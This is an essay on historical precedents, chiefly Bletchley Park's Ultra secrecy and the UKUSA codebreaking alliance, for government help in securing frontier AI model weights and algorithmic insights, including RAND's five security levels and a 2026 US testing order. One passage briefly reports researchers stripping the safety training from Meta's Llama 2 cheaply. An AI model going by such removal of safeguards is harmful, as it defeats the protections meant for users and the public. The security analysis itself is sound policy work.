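# Historical precedents for government involvement in securing advanced AI development

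## What there is to protect in frontier AI, and what a government can do about it

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that develop them, usually called labs. The leading American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their newest models can find and exploit software flaws. Since 2024, writers and officials have argued about how far governments should go to protect such models from theft, leaks and misuse. They draw largely on the history of Second World War codebreaking, the atomic bomb project, and later disputes over who could publish research on nuclear physics and encryption. In those cases governments ran secret technical work themselves, shared it with allies, or tried to restrict such work in private hands. Whether the comparison holds for AI depends first on what a lab has that is worth stealing.

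### Model weights and algorithmic insights

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step, using huge quantities of data, until the model performs well, so the file contains the result of everything the lab spent. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together, but may be able to work that out from the file.

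A thief can also remove the lab's safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, described in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* how his research group stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Leaks cannot be undone, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked.

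Still, some features of model weights help a defender. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so moving them takes time and shows up in network traffic. Few employees need to read the whole file, because most work can go through an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the weights.

Algorithmic insights have none of these advantages. They are the techniques and know-how that let a lab get a better model from the same chips and data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), includes among them new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, methods for improving a model after its main training, and tricks for running it more cheaply. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012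 and 2023. Some of the most valuable insights are tiny, and experts at a workshop held for the report thought that one like the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training recipe may exist at once as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it, so securing the code does not protect what those people remember.

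The two thefts also benefit the thief differently. Stolen weights provide one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. A rival who had obtained that method before its publication would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models. However well a lab keeps such a secret, though, somebody else may discover the same idea independently, in some cases within weeks, and the secret then loses most of its value.

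### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* proposes a common scale for the protection of weights. Each security level (SL) describes a system that can withstand a stronger attacker than the level below it can.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Regular software updates, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
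| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

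RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 systems only as ones that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach at that time and wrote that achieving all of it would likely take help from the national security community. Part of the reason was that labs have to serve customers over the internet, and nobody sold hardware that would let them do that while keeping the weights as isolated as SL5 requires. Governments also know about attacks that companies don't. Many of the security officials and experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a company that plans from published incidents will prepare for too little.

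This is expert judgement. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would already suffice against everyone, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. In his 2024 talk, Ladish made a separate case for government involvement that depends less on technical secrets. He guessed that SL5 might consume about a third of a lab's budget, which would put the lab behind competitors that didn't spend as much. On that argument, the government is needed to make every lab spend the money, even if the labs could do the engineering alone.

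The form that state help would take is clearer for some measures than for others. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up five parallel levels for protecting insights and concluded that the top two, which call for shielded rooms, background checks to government standard and limits on researchers' travel, might need government support. They expect more friction than with protecting weights, because the restrictions affect ordinary conversation among colleagues.

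State protection has also failed, sometimes badly. Ladish recalled that Chinese state hackers stole design plans for the F-35 fighter through less secure companies in its supply chain. They also took 22 million records from the US government's own personnel files, including material from security checks.

Estimates of the labs' current security come from outsiders. In February 2024 Ladish put most labs between SL2 and SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay of June 2026, put them at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, lets only approved programs run and limits how fast data can leave its network, though it enforces that limit in the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. The essay also lists recent lapses. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed source code for one of its products. In April an unauthorised group used a contractor's access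 to reach Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, on the day its limited release began. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* puts security first among the areas in which the company must "quickly and dramatically improve". In May Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a written standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

### The vocabulary of state secrecy

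SL5's comparison with top-secret intelligence draws on a system of rules much older than AI. A few terms from that system recur throughout the history.

Signals intelligence means gathering intelligence by intercepting and decrypting other people's communications, as the British did at Bletchley Park when they read German military radio messages. Communications security means protecting one's own communications from interception and decryption, as an embassy does when it enciphers its telegrams home. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) has long done both, and it now also evaluates AI models.

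Classification means that a government legally marks information as secret and sets penalties for unauthorised disclosure. An official who leaked a classified test for AI models to a newspaper would risk prosecution. Clearance is official permission for a person or a facility to hold such information, granted after a background check. American applicants answer questions about debts, past relationships and foreign contacts on a form called the SF-86, because a blackmailer could use any of these against them. Compartmentation, or "need to know", divides secret work so that each person learns only what the job requires. A machinist may make one part from a drawing for years without finding out what it belongs to.

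### What a government can do

Governments can intervene in several ways, which differ mainly in how much control moves from the company to the state. The lightest is advice, as when an intelligence service warns a lab that a particular group is trying to get in and the lab decides what to do. A government can also set voluntary or binding standards for how labs store model weights. It can vet lab staff, as it already does for defence contractors, with checks that no private employer could run.

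Testing before release goes further, giving officials early knowledge of what a model can do and, if the lab waits for their verdict, some power over the release date. Export control requires a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and these recipients can include a lab's own customers and employees. Classification makes the information itself a state secret. Ownership goes furthest, with the government running the project as it ran the wartime bomb programme that some writers invoke when they call for an AI Manhattan Project.

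Heavier government intervention doesn't necessarily protect better against theft. Standards and vetting make model weights harder to steal. Testing and export controls mostly govern who may use a model and when, and a lab could comply with both while leaving its weights poorly guarded.

### What the United States does as of December 2026

The American government has concentrated on testing and export control. The central document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmark for how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers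 may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. Participation is voluntary, and the order specifies that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing. The 30-day period was a compromise. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

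Very little of Trump's order concerns the theft of model weights. Its statement of purpose mentions theft by adversaries, and the government must protect the models it receives, but the order sets no security standard for labs and does not require vetting of their staff. The closest it comes to security advice is a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, through which agencies and companies share software flaws and patches. Only the benchmark is classified, not the models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts. The department reversed the decision on 1 July.

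Officials finished the voluntary framework by the beginning of August, then told a handful of firms that they would not publish it, Semafor reported in *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor a lab has to disclose a review or its result, although OpenAI has said that it submitted its Astra model. In June, officials had already told the Commerce Department's testing unit to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

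On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they disclosed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement.

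There is a serious case for some of this secrecy. A columnist at Semafor argued that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the tests may stay classified but wants the threshold published. She points out that for decades export rules stated the bit lengths at which encryption products came under control, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. Her argument seems right up to a point, but a company already knows the bit length its product uses, whereas it has to test a model to learn how well it can hack. A public threshold for AI would therefore have to reveal something about the testing.

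Secrecy also makes it hard to check the people who apply the rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body in a position to catch mistakes. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. Its best evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI said it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI complied even though the request was not based on any published rule.

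### Four questions for the historical cases

Earlier governments made similar choices about ciphers and bombs, and four questions help compare those cases with AI. The first is who held the secret at the start. A state that develops a technology in its own laboratories already controls it, whereas frontier AI begins in companies. The second is how the holders kept the secret, whether by law, by oath, with guards and fences, or by telling each worker very little. The third is what leaked, and through whom. Stolen blueprints are fairly similar to stolen weights, while a design that a physicist carries in memory is closer to an algorithmic insight. The fourth is what harm the secrecy did, such as slowing research, causing quarrels with allies, hiding mistakes that outsiders might have caught, or shutting able people out of the work.

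## Bletchley Park: a secret kept by about ten thousand people

Britain's wartime codebreaking belonged to the state from the start. The Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), a small Foreign Office agency, took over Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, in 1938 and moved in for the war in August 1939. It had about 130 staff that year and nearly 10,000 by 1945, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). Roughly 10,000 more people worked at the listening stations that picked up enemy radio messages. Very few of them spoke publicly about the work until 1974.

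### What GC&CS had to hide

The German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a portable machine whose wheels turned as the operator typed, so that the same letter came out differently each time. Sender and receiver used the same setting, which they usually changed once a day. Smith (2021), in *Bletchley Park and Big Science*, writes that GC&CS had largely given up on the military Enigma by 1939, when it learned that Polish cryptanalysts had broken it for a time with machines of their own. Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, then designed an electromechanical device called the bombe. The codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, often based on earlier messages, and the bombe searched for settings that could have turned that phrase into the intercepted letters.

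German high commands also used a more complex machine, made by Lorenz, to encipher teleprinter messages. GC&CS used Colossus, one of the first programmable electronic computers, against that cipher. The Allies called the intelligence from such high-grade ciphers Ultra.

Germany could have ruined Ultra without stealing anything. If it had merely suspected that Britain was reading its messages, it could have changed its machines and procedures, and every front would have lost the source at once. Gordon Welchman, the mathematician who improved Turing's bombe, wrote in 1944 that the equipment had only just been good enough and that small German improvements might still defeat it. The most dangerous secret anyone at Bletchley knew was therefore that the codebreaking worked, and a single sentence could have revealed it.

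### The company and the engineers who built the machines

GC&CS could not build its own machines, so it contracted the British Tabulating Machine Company (BTM), which made punched-card equipment, to build the bombes. The first arrived in May 1940, and an internal history described "long and bitter battles" over the expense and over whether the machine would work. Each bombe stood over six feet high, contained about ten miles of wire and cost £7,500, when a Spitfire cost £9,000. BTM had delivered as few as six by late summer 1941, and quarrels over who could use them helped to end Alastair Denniston's tenure as head of the agency in 1942. By 1945 GC&CS had about 200. BTM staff also ran the agency's card index, which at its peak used two million punched cards a week, according to Sigint Historian (2022).

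The Post Office, which ran Britain's telephones, built Colossus. Tommy Flowers and his team at its research station in north London finished the first one in 11 months. It had over 1,500 electronic valves and read 5,000 characters a second from paper tape. GC&CS eventually had ten.

The government hid the payments as well. In 1941 the salaries of Post Office technicians on loan to GC&CS appeared in an appendix to the published estimates as "free services rendered". Other money came through the secret services budget, and Smith concludes that nobody can now establish what Bletchley cost.

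### Teaching ordinary people to keep quiet

The first recruits came largely from the universities, and many were hand-picked. Later the armed forces supplied most of the staff, accounting for 5,599 of the 8,955 people there in January 1945. Women from the Royal Naval Service ran the bombes and Colossus. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, recruiters watched women during basic training and chose some for jobs they would not be allowed to discuss.

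Every newcomer read and signed an extract from the Official Secrets Act, which made it a crime to disclose government secrets, and signed again on leaving. In 1942 GC&CS put Henry Hayward in charge of all security. *Security at Bletchley Park* (2022), which a former historian of GCHQ, the agency's successor, published under the name Sigint Historian, describes what Hayward did. About thirty recruits arrived each Monday and heard a lecture a few days later. Codebreaking staff learned what the work achieved and how loose talk could end it. Support staff heard nothing about methods, and messengers and cooks heard only that they must not be inquisitive or repeat what they saw and overheard. Afterwards everyone signed a paper that suggested answers to everyday questions. Hayward noted who was slow to return it, as a sign that they might be unreliable. Now and then censors read all the post in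 the district for a week or so. They always found indiscreet letters but never a really serious breach.

Physical security was poor. During an exercise in 1943 the Home Guard got in at night by unbolting a section of fence with a spanner. Locked cupboards opened far enough for someone to reach inside, and people passed their entry cards to each other through the fence. The first cover story was that the site had to do with London's air defence, but anyone could have exposed it by asking a simple question of the linguists and historians who lodged nearby. GC&CS replaced it with a vague title, Government Communications Headquarters, which the Army undermined by sending soldiers about the town with "Intelligence Corps" on their shoulders. In February 1945 the magazine *CHESS* printed a photograph, with names, of the Bletchley team that had beaten Oxford University, which could have led readers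 to wonder why several of Britain's best players worked in an obscure railway town.

Compartmentation did much to keep the secret within Bletchley Park. Hut 6 broke German army and air force messages and passed them to Hut 3 for translation and interpretation. Hut 3's staff could not enter Hut 6. A former GCHQ historian guesses in *Personnel Security at Bletchley Park* (Sigint Historian, 2022) that at most 15% of the staff turned intercepted messages into intelligence and that perhaps 2% created or handled the finished product. The separation also made the agency less efficient. Dilly Knox, a senior codebreaker, reportedly complained that he could hardly judge whether he needed to know something before he knew what it was.

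### From the huts to the battlefield

Ultra was useless unless commanders received it. At first GC&CS passed decrypts off as reports from secret agents, among them Boniface, an invented super-spy in the German state. In April 1940 only about 30 officers outside GC&CS and its sister agency, the Secret Intelligence Service, knew the true source. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a history prepared for the American board that oversaw communications intelligence, records the British codebreaker John Tiltman's recollection that the disguise did not always work. Some officers guessed the truth, and GC&CS had no control over what they did with it. Others believed the story and threw the reports away because they took the agents for scoundrels.

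GC&CS therefore set up Special Liaison Units, small teams of cipher staff who travelled with the main field headquarters. They deciphered each message, delivered it by hand to the few people entitled to read it, and made sure it was destroyed. The units answered to GC&CS, not to the general they served.

The British rules, which the U.S. War Department (1943) accepted for its own officers, normally limited Ultra to the commanders of armies and air forces, their personal representatives and their senior intelligence and operations officers. Readers had to burn each message after acting on it. Their orders to lower units could not repeat the exact time or place of a German operation that Ultra had revealed, and they could tell pilots only what might have come from another source, such as air reconnaissance. Nobody could attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed unless air or land reconnaissance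 had also taken place. Under the rules, a momentary advantage in battle did not justify any risk to the source.

A US Army study in the NSA's records gives an example from near the German town of Marburg. Early one morning a decrypt revealed that the Germans had gathered a large number of vehicles in some woods. The news went at once to two cleared officers at the American air command concerned, who ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods rather than an attack. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command could now act on his report. It diverted fighter-bombers that were already nearby, and by the end of the day the airmen claimed more than 400 vehicles destroyed. German survivors had seen a reconnaissance plane followed by bombers, which was not unusual. A captured bomber pilot could have told the Germans only about the sighting.

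Besides using reconnaissance, the Allies bombed extra targets to disguise their reliance on Ultra. In March 1945 Ultra revealed that two factories made all the medium howitzer ammunition for Germany's western front. American bombers destroyed both within hours and hit at least two similar targets nearby as cover. According to the Army study, commanders responsible for winning a battle sometimes found it almost impossible to resist using Ultra improperly.

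The number of people cleared to read Ultra by the end of the war is hard to determine because the rules listed posts rather than individuals. The U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which covered the Pacific and Asia, listed six posts for an army headquarters and allowed others by special permission. The total across all Allied headquarters must have been many times the 30 people cleared in 1940.

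### John Cairncross

The Soviet Union learned the secret during the war. John Cairncross, whose Soviet controller had encouraged him to seek a job in British intelligence, worked as a translator in Hut 3. He handled finished intelligence that most of his colleagues never saw, and he passed decrypts to Moscow. The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* describes a 1964 interview in Ohio in which he admitted to an officer of MI5, the British security service, that the Soviets had recruited him in 1936. Markson's *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years* (2025) reports that he spied until 1951.

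Popular accounts say that Cairncross passed 5,832 documents to the Soviets and helped the Red Army win the battle of Kursk in 1943. Sigint Historian finds the Kursk claim absurd, since a single decrypt usually held only a little information about one unit and would have reached Moscow days or weeks late. Files released in 2025 weaken the claim further, since he first told MI5 that his material had decided a different battle, at Kharkov, according to Sigint Historian's *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (2025). Cairncross probably did more damage by revealing that Britain was breaking high-grade German ciphers by machine, which Soviet specialists could use to estimate how secure their own ciphers were. In 1949 he took a former colleague to lunch and asked whether GCHQ was having the same success with Soviet messages.

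Secrecy may also have made it harder to catch spies. MI5 suspected an RAF officer, Duncan Taylor, of communist sympathies, and his wife came from a family of Soviet agents. In 1943 MI5 learned from a tapped telephone that he was now in Bletchley, but did not follow this up. Sigint Historian suggests that the officer who read the transcript did not know what Bletchley was. Taylor may well have been harmless, but MI5 could not properly vet people for Bletchley when its own staff didn't know what the place was for.

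### The British cipher that Germany read

While Bletchley read German messages, the German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, were reading British ones. By April 1940 they could read up to 30% of British naval signals, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. New British codes set them back that August, but they recovered by breaking Naval Cipher No. 3, which the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. In December 1942 they were reading 80% of its messages, and early the next year they sometimes saw a convoy's orders ten to twenty hours before the ships carried them out. According to Winter (1991), the German navy's ciphers were the hardest to break of any German service's, while the Royal Navy's were at times the easiest of any British service's.

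The Independent's *Revealed* reports that the Americans warned British naval intelligence in 1941 that its codes were insecure, and that Bletchley had discovered by August 1942 that the Germans had broken Naval Cipher No. 3. The Admiralty did not replace the cipher until June 1943. The newspaper blames the delay for thousands of deaths at sea, but U-boats also found convoys by other means, so nobody can say how many of those sailors an earlier replacement would have saved.

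*Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a declassified American study, dates firm proof to May 1943, a few weeks before the new cipher came into use. Much of the evidence lay in U-boat messages, which Bletchley could not read for most of 1942. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had worried about Enigma and moved them to a stronger version without any proof that the British had broken the old one. The Admiralty had better grounds for suspicion but kept its cipher for another ten months. Replacing code books across hundreds of ships was slow, and divided responsibility also contributed to the delay. GC&CS could advise on the safety of British ciphers, but the Admiralty chose and issued its own.

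In 1942 Britain had some of the best codebreakers in the world. They knew about the leak but could not make the Navy close it. This episode counts against an assumption in arguments for government help with AI security, that a state good at stealing secrets will also be good at protecting them.

### Did the silence hold back British computing?

The secret outlasted the war by 29 years. In 1974 the government let F. W. Winterbotham, a retired intelligence officer, publish a memoir called *The Ultra Secret*. Smith notes that officials were already struggling to contain the story by then, and that they kept withholding technical details after the book came out.

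Flowers's career is the best evidence that the silence did harm. He knew by 1944 that a machine with more than a thousand valves could run reliably, which many engineers doubted. After the war he burned his Colossus drawings on orders. As the story is usually told, the Bank of England then refused him a loan to build a similar machine because it did not believe it would work, and he could not say that he had already built several. Turing had the same difficulty at the National Physical Laboratory, where colleagues thought his design for a computer too ambitious and he could not tell them what he had seen at Bletchley. A reduced version first ran in 1950. The Americans had unveiled ENIAC, their own large electronic computer, in 1946, and for decades most people believed it was the first such machine.

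Yet British computing did well in those same years. Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, founded a computing laboratory at Manchester, where in June 1948 engineers ran the first program stored in an electronic computer's own memory. Cambridge followed in 1949 with a machine based on publicly available American ideas. Ferranti delivered one of the first commercial computers in 1951. Colossus did a narrow job and did not store its program, so other builders would have learned less from its design than they did from ENIAC's publicity.

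The knowledge that such machines worked mattered more, and Newman and Turing could use it without disclosing it, much as AI researchers who change jobs take algorithmic insights with them. Britain lost ground later, in the 1950s and 1960s, to American manufacturers with a far larger home market and heavy military orders. The secrecy probably kept Flowers from a second career and delayed some projects, but it explains little of that decline.

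### Ultra's few readers and AI's many customers

People in the AI debate mention Bletchley more for its name than for its security. In November 2023, the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at the site, which is associated with Turing and early computers. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Writers who want the state to run AI development cite the Manhattan Project more often, although Bletchley would be a stronger example of wartime secrecy because Germany never found out about the codebreaking.

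Ultra went to a small number of sworn officers, while labs sell their models to the public. This difference weakens the comparison, but it matters less for protecting model weights, because customers receive a model's answers without holding its weights, much as generals received decrypts without seeing a bombe. A lab could therefore adopt something like the separation between Hut 3 and Hut 6 and keep all its customers, though serving them online makes the isolation that SL5 requires hard to achieve. Customers can also use a model's answers to train another model, however well the lab guards the weights.

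Labs advertise what their models can do in order to sell them, whereas Ultra would have lost most of its value once Germany knew of it. The rule about cover sources would make sense only for a model that a government used in secret, for instance to find flaws in an adversary's software before the model's release. Each attack might reveal what the model could do, so the government would need another plausible explanation for its success, as the air command at Marburg did. It would also have to trust everyone who read the model's output. At Bletchley, the Soviet spy Cairncross was among the few who read the finished intelligence.

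## The Anglo-American codebreaking alliance and the Five Eyes

Britain told the United States in early 1941 that it was reading Enigma messages. The United States was still neutral, and GC&CS, Britain's codebreaking agency, had no authority over anyone the Americans might tell. Over the next fifteen years the two countries wrote down rules for sharing such secrets and extended them to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The five countries still cooperate as the Five Eyes. In 2026 two of them had a dispute over who could test frontier AI models, and when.

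### Two Purple machines for the Enigma secret

In June 1940 the US Navy rejected the first British offer to exchange codebreaking material. The US Army was keener. On 5 September General George Strong cabled Washington from London to ask whether it would exchange full information on German, Italian and Japanese codes. The Navy later complained that Strong had acted on his own, but Benson's *The Origin of U.S.-British Communications Intelligence Cooperation (1940-41)* shows that the Army's codebreakers had drafted a similar proposal four days earlier. By the end of the month they also had something valuable to trade, because they had built a copy of the machine that enciphered Japan's diplomatic messages, which they called Purple, and could read those messages. President Roosevelt approved the exchange in October.

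Four junior officers, led by the Army's Captain Abraham Sinkov, sailed in January 1941 with two Purple machines. In return, and with Churchill's approval, GC&CS told them about Enigma. The officers had to swear secrecy, and Sinkov could pass the secret on to only three people, whom he named in advance. According to Benson, the British let them take no notes on Enigma and gave them no documents on how to solve it, so the Americans could not have repeated the British success from what they heard. The NSA's *The International Agreements* (2021) instead describes free access to all of Bletchley Park and permission to take whatever notes they wanted. Both accounts could be right if the ban covered only Enigma. The two naval officers in the group later refused to tell even the American naval attaché in London what they were doing there, and left the embassy under threat of court martial.

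The British now had working machines, while the Americans had a description. Burke (2001) writes that throughout the war American officers accused the British of breaking promises made during the visit, and that many suspected them of wanting to dominate work on German military communications. GC&CS did want to keep that work to itself, partly because every new centre that worked on Enigma was another place from which the secret could leak. When Denniston, still its head, visited Washington in August 1941, he was troubled that the US Navy had begun its own attack on the German naval Enigma. He had hoped that the Americans would concentrate on Japan.

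### The agreements of 1942 and 1943

During 1942, the head of the US Navy's codebreaking section became convinced that the British had broken the U-boats' stronger Enigma and were hiding the fact. A timeline by the Codes and Ciphers Heritage Trust confirms that Bletchley could not read it at the time. On 3 September his section proposed to develop American bombes for the new machine. That month Edward Travis, who had replaced Denniston, travelled to Washington and agreed to exchange intercepted messages, recovered settings and the guessed phrases that the bombes needed.

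The two navies' bargain became known as the Holden Agreement, which the National Cryptologic Foundation's *On This Date in Cryptologic History* calendar (2023) dates to 2 October 1942. It also covered Japan. In the *U. S. Navy Department Agreement with the Admiralty*, Travis proposed that Britain stop breaking Japanese naval codes at Kilindini in Kenya and keep only a unit there to read messages using other stations' solutions. Britain would also disband a unit it ran jointly with Australia. Relations between the navies were fairly smooth after that.

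The US Army had a harder time getting access to Enigma. From late 1942 the War Department pressed for full access, including the means of breaking the cipher, in what *The Army-British COMINT Agreements of 1943* calls the "ENIGMA crisis". The Army, too, had started building a bombe. It signed the contract in December 1942 and showed the machine to Turing in February. By then, if Britain had refused, the Americans would probably soon have been working on Enigma anyway, without British security rules.

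On 17 May 1943 Travis and General Strong, by then head of Army intelligence, signed the BRUSA agreement. The text, which the U.S. War Department approved in June, gave the United States the main responsibility for reading Japanese army and air force codes and Britain the main responsibility for German and Italian ones. Each side agreed to share everything it learned about the signals and ciphers of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services. The agreement did not cover traffic from neutral countries or enemy civilian sources.

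In exchange, the Americans accepted the British rules for handling Ultra. An appendix on German machine ciphers left much of the control with the British. American staff would break German settings in Britain, on British machines, and would not transfer elsewhere except for very urgent reasons. The director of GC&CS made the final decisions on security and on what went to commanders in the field. Strong recommended the deal to his chief of staff partly because it would give Americans the experience they needed to become independent.

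Another clause of BRUSA obliged each country to warn the other without delay if it learned that an enemy had broken one of the other's ciphers. American officers had already given the Royal Navy such a warning in 1941, to little effect. The agreement did not oblige the country that received a warning to replace its cipher.

### What the agreement of March 1946 required

The wartime agreements dealt with the Axis powers, so the two countries needed a new one for peacetime. The American board for communications intelligence, ANCIB, and its British counterpart, the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB), settled the wording on 1 November 1945. ANCIB's minutes (1945) record that they worked from a draft by the board's secretariat and a Mr Hinsley, the Bletchley analyst who later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence. The two countries signed on 5 March 1946. They first called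 this agreement BRUSA as well, and renamed it UKUSA in 1954 at Britain's request, according to a history quoted by the blog Lux Ex Umbra (2008). The National Archives released the British copy in June 2010.

ANCIB's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945) has twelve short clauses. It covers every stage of work on foreign communications, from interception and captured code books to decryption and translation. An appendix commits each side to hand over the resulting intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", even if it believes the other already has the same material.

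A country could withhold results only if it asked and its partner agreed, but it could decide on its own to withhold a method when its "special interests" required. It then had to notify its partner and describe the method well enough to convey its importance. If both countries followed these rules, each knew roughly what the other was withholding.

The clauses of November 1945 define foreign communications to exclude those of the United States, the British Empire and the Commonwealth, which means only that the duty to share did not apply to those communications. The clauses contain no promise by the parties not to spy on one another, although Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* described the agreement that way when the governments released these papers in 2010.

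BRUSA's division of targets by enemy did not last beyond the war. Under the appendices of February 1946, each country chose the work that suited its own needs, and the two removed unwanted duplication as they went along. A later version, in LSIB's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), rejects the large-scale allocation of tasks as "undesirable and impracticable". A country that gives up a target depends on its partner for intelligence on it, which is easier to accept during a war.

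Neither country could deal with a third party on communications intelligence without the other's consent, and if it did, it had to share what it gained with the other. Neither could reveal the agreement's existence to a third party. Each also needed the other's consent to pass the intelligence to anyone who would use it for commercial purposes.

These clauses depended on common security rules, the *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946). Each government could write its own detailed regulations but had to show them to the other before issuing them. Only "indoctrinated" people could see the material, meaning those who needed it for their work and whom officials had told about its source. Everyone who worked on the material had to pass special security enquiries, as did most of those who received it. Both boards kept complete lists of indoctrinated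 people and told each other roughly how many there were and which departments they worked in. The duty of silence had no time limit and still applied if the information appeared in a newspaper.

Each country also posted liaison officers to the other, normally with free access to the sections that produced the intelligence. Their job was to pass on requests and material, but they could also see how their hosts treated that material.

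The codebreaking agreement was unenforceable, and either country could leave at any time by giving notice. A signed promise to cooperate meant little if one side lost interest. In August 1946, five months after the signing, Congress passed the law that ended the wartime nuclear partnership with Britain. The codebreaking agreement lasted, probably because each country kept producing intelligence that the other wanted.

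### How Canada, Australia and New Zealand came in

Britain's self-governing dominions did not sign the 1946 agreement, but they did not count as third parties either. London would tell Washington about its arrangements with them. The Americans could deal directly with Canada once they had heard the views of the London Signal Intelligence Board, but needed the board's approval to deal with the other dominions. Any dominion that took part had to accept the clauses on third parties, security and commercial use. According to the NSA, the agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

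Australia had meanwhile lost the trust of the United States. Soviet telegrams decrypted by the American Venona project showed that secret British papers were reaching Moscow through Australia's Department of External Affairs. The head of MI5 flew to Australia in February 1948 to press for better security. In mid-1948 the United States stopped sending Australia classified information. Prime Minister Ben Chifley set up the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, modelled on MI5, in March 1949, and the United States restored access in stages. A conference in Melbourne in September 1953 then laid the foundations for Australia's full participation in the codebreaking alliance.

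According to the mid-1950s text, Britain had required the three newcomers, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to give an "unequivocal acceptance" of the common regulations before it would work with them. It would continue only as long as they kept to those regulations.

The newcomers remained junior partners even after they met the standard. Britain and the United States gave them only the technical material relevant to their tasks, and neither could pass on the other's intelligence without the other's consent. The codebreaking centre in Melbourne was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation, but GCHQ controlled its technical work. The NSA decided which of the centre's tasks to share in, and GCHQ had to tell the NSA before agreeing to any new ones.

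The United States made a similar bargain with Britain over weapons. Published State Department papers from 1950 pair a decision to resume exchanging information on guided missiles with a security agreement between the two countries' chiefs of staff. Each side would try to keep the other's classification markings and would not pass the information to a third country without consent.

The rule worked on Australia because the penalty was serious, and because Chifley's government knew what Washington objected to and could build something to fix it. But the penalty applied only to discovered leaks. Cairncross, the Soviet spy at Bletchley, was still a British official in good standing when the 1946 agreement came into force. Britain also had far more to offer than Australia did, so the United States would have lost much more by cutting it off.

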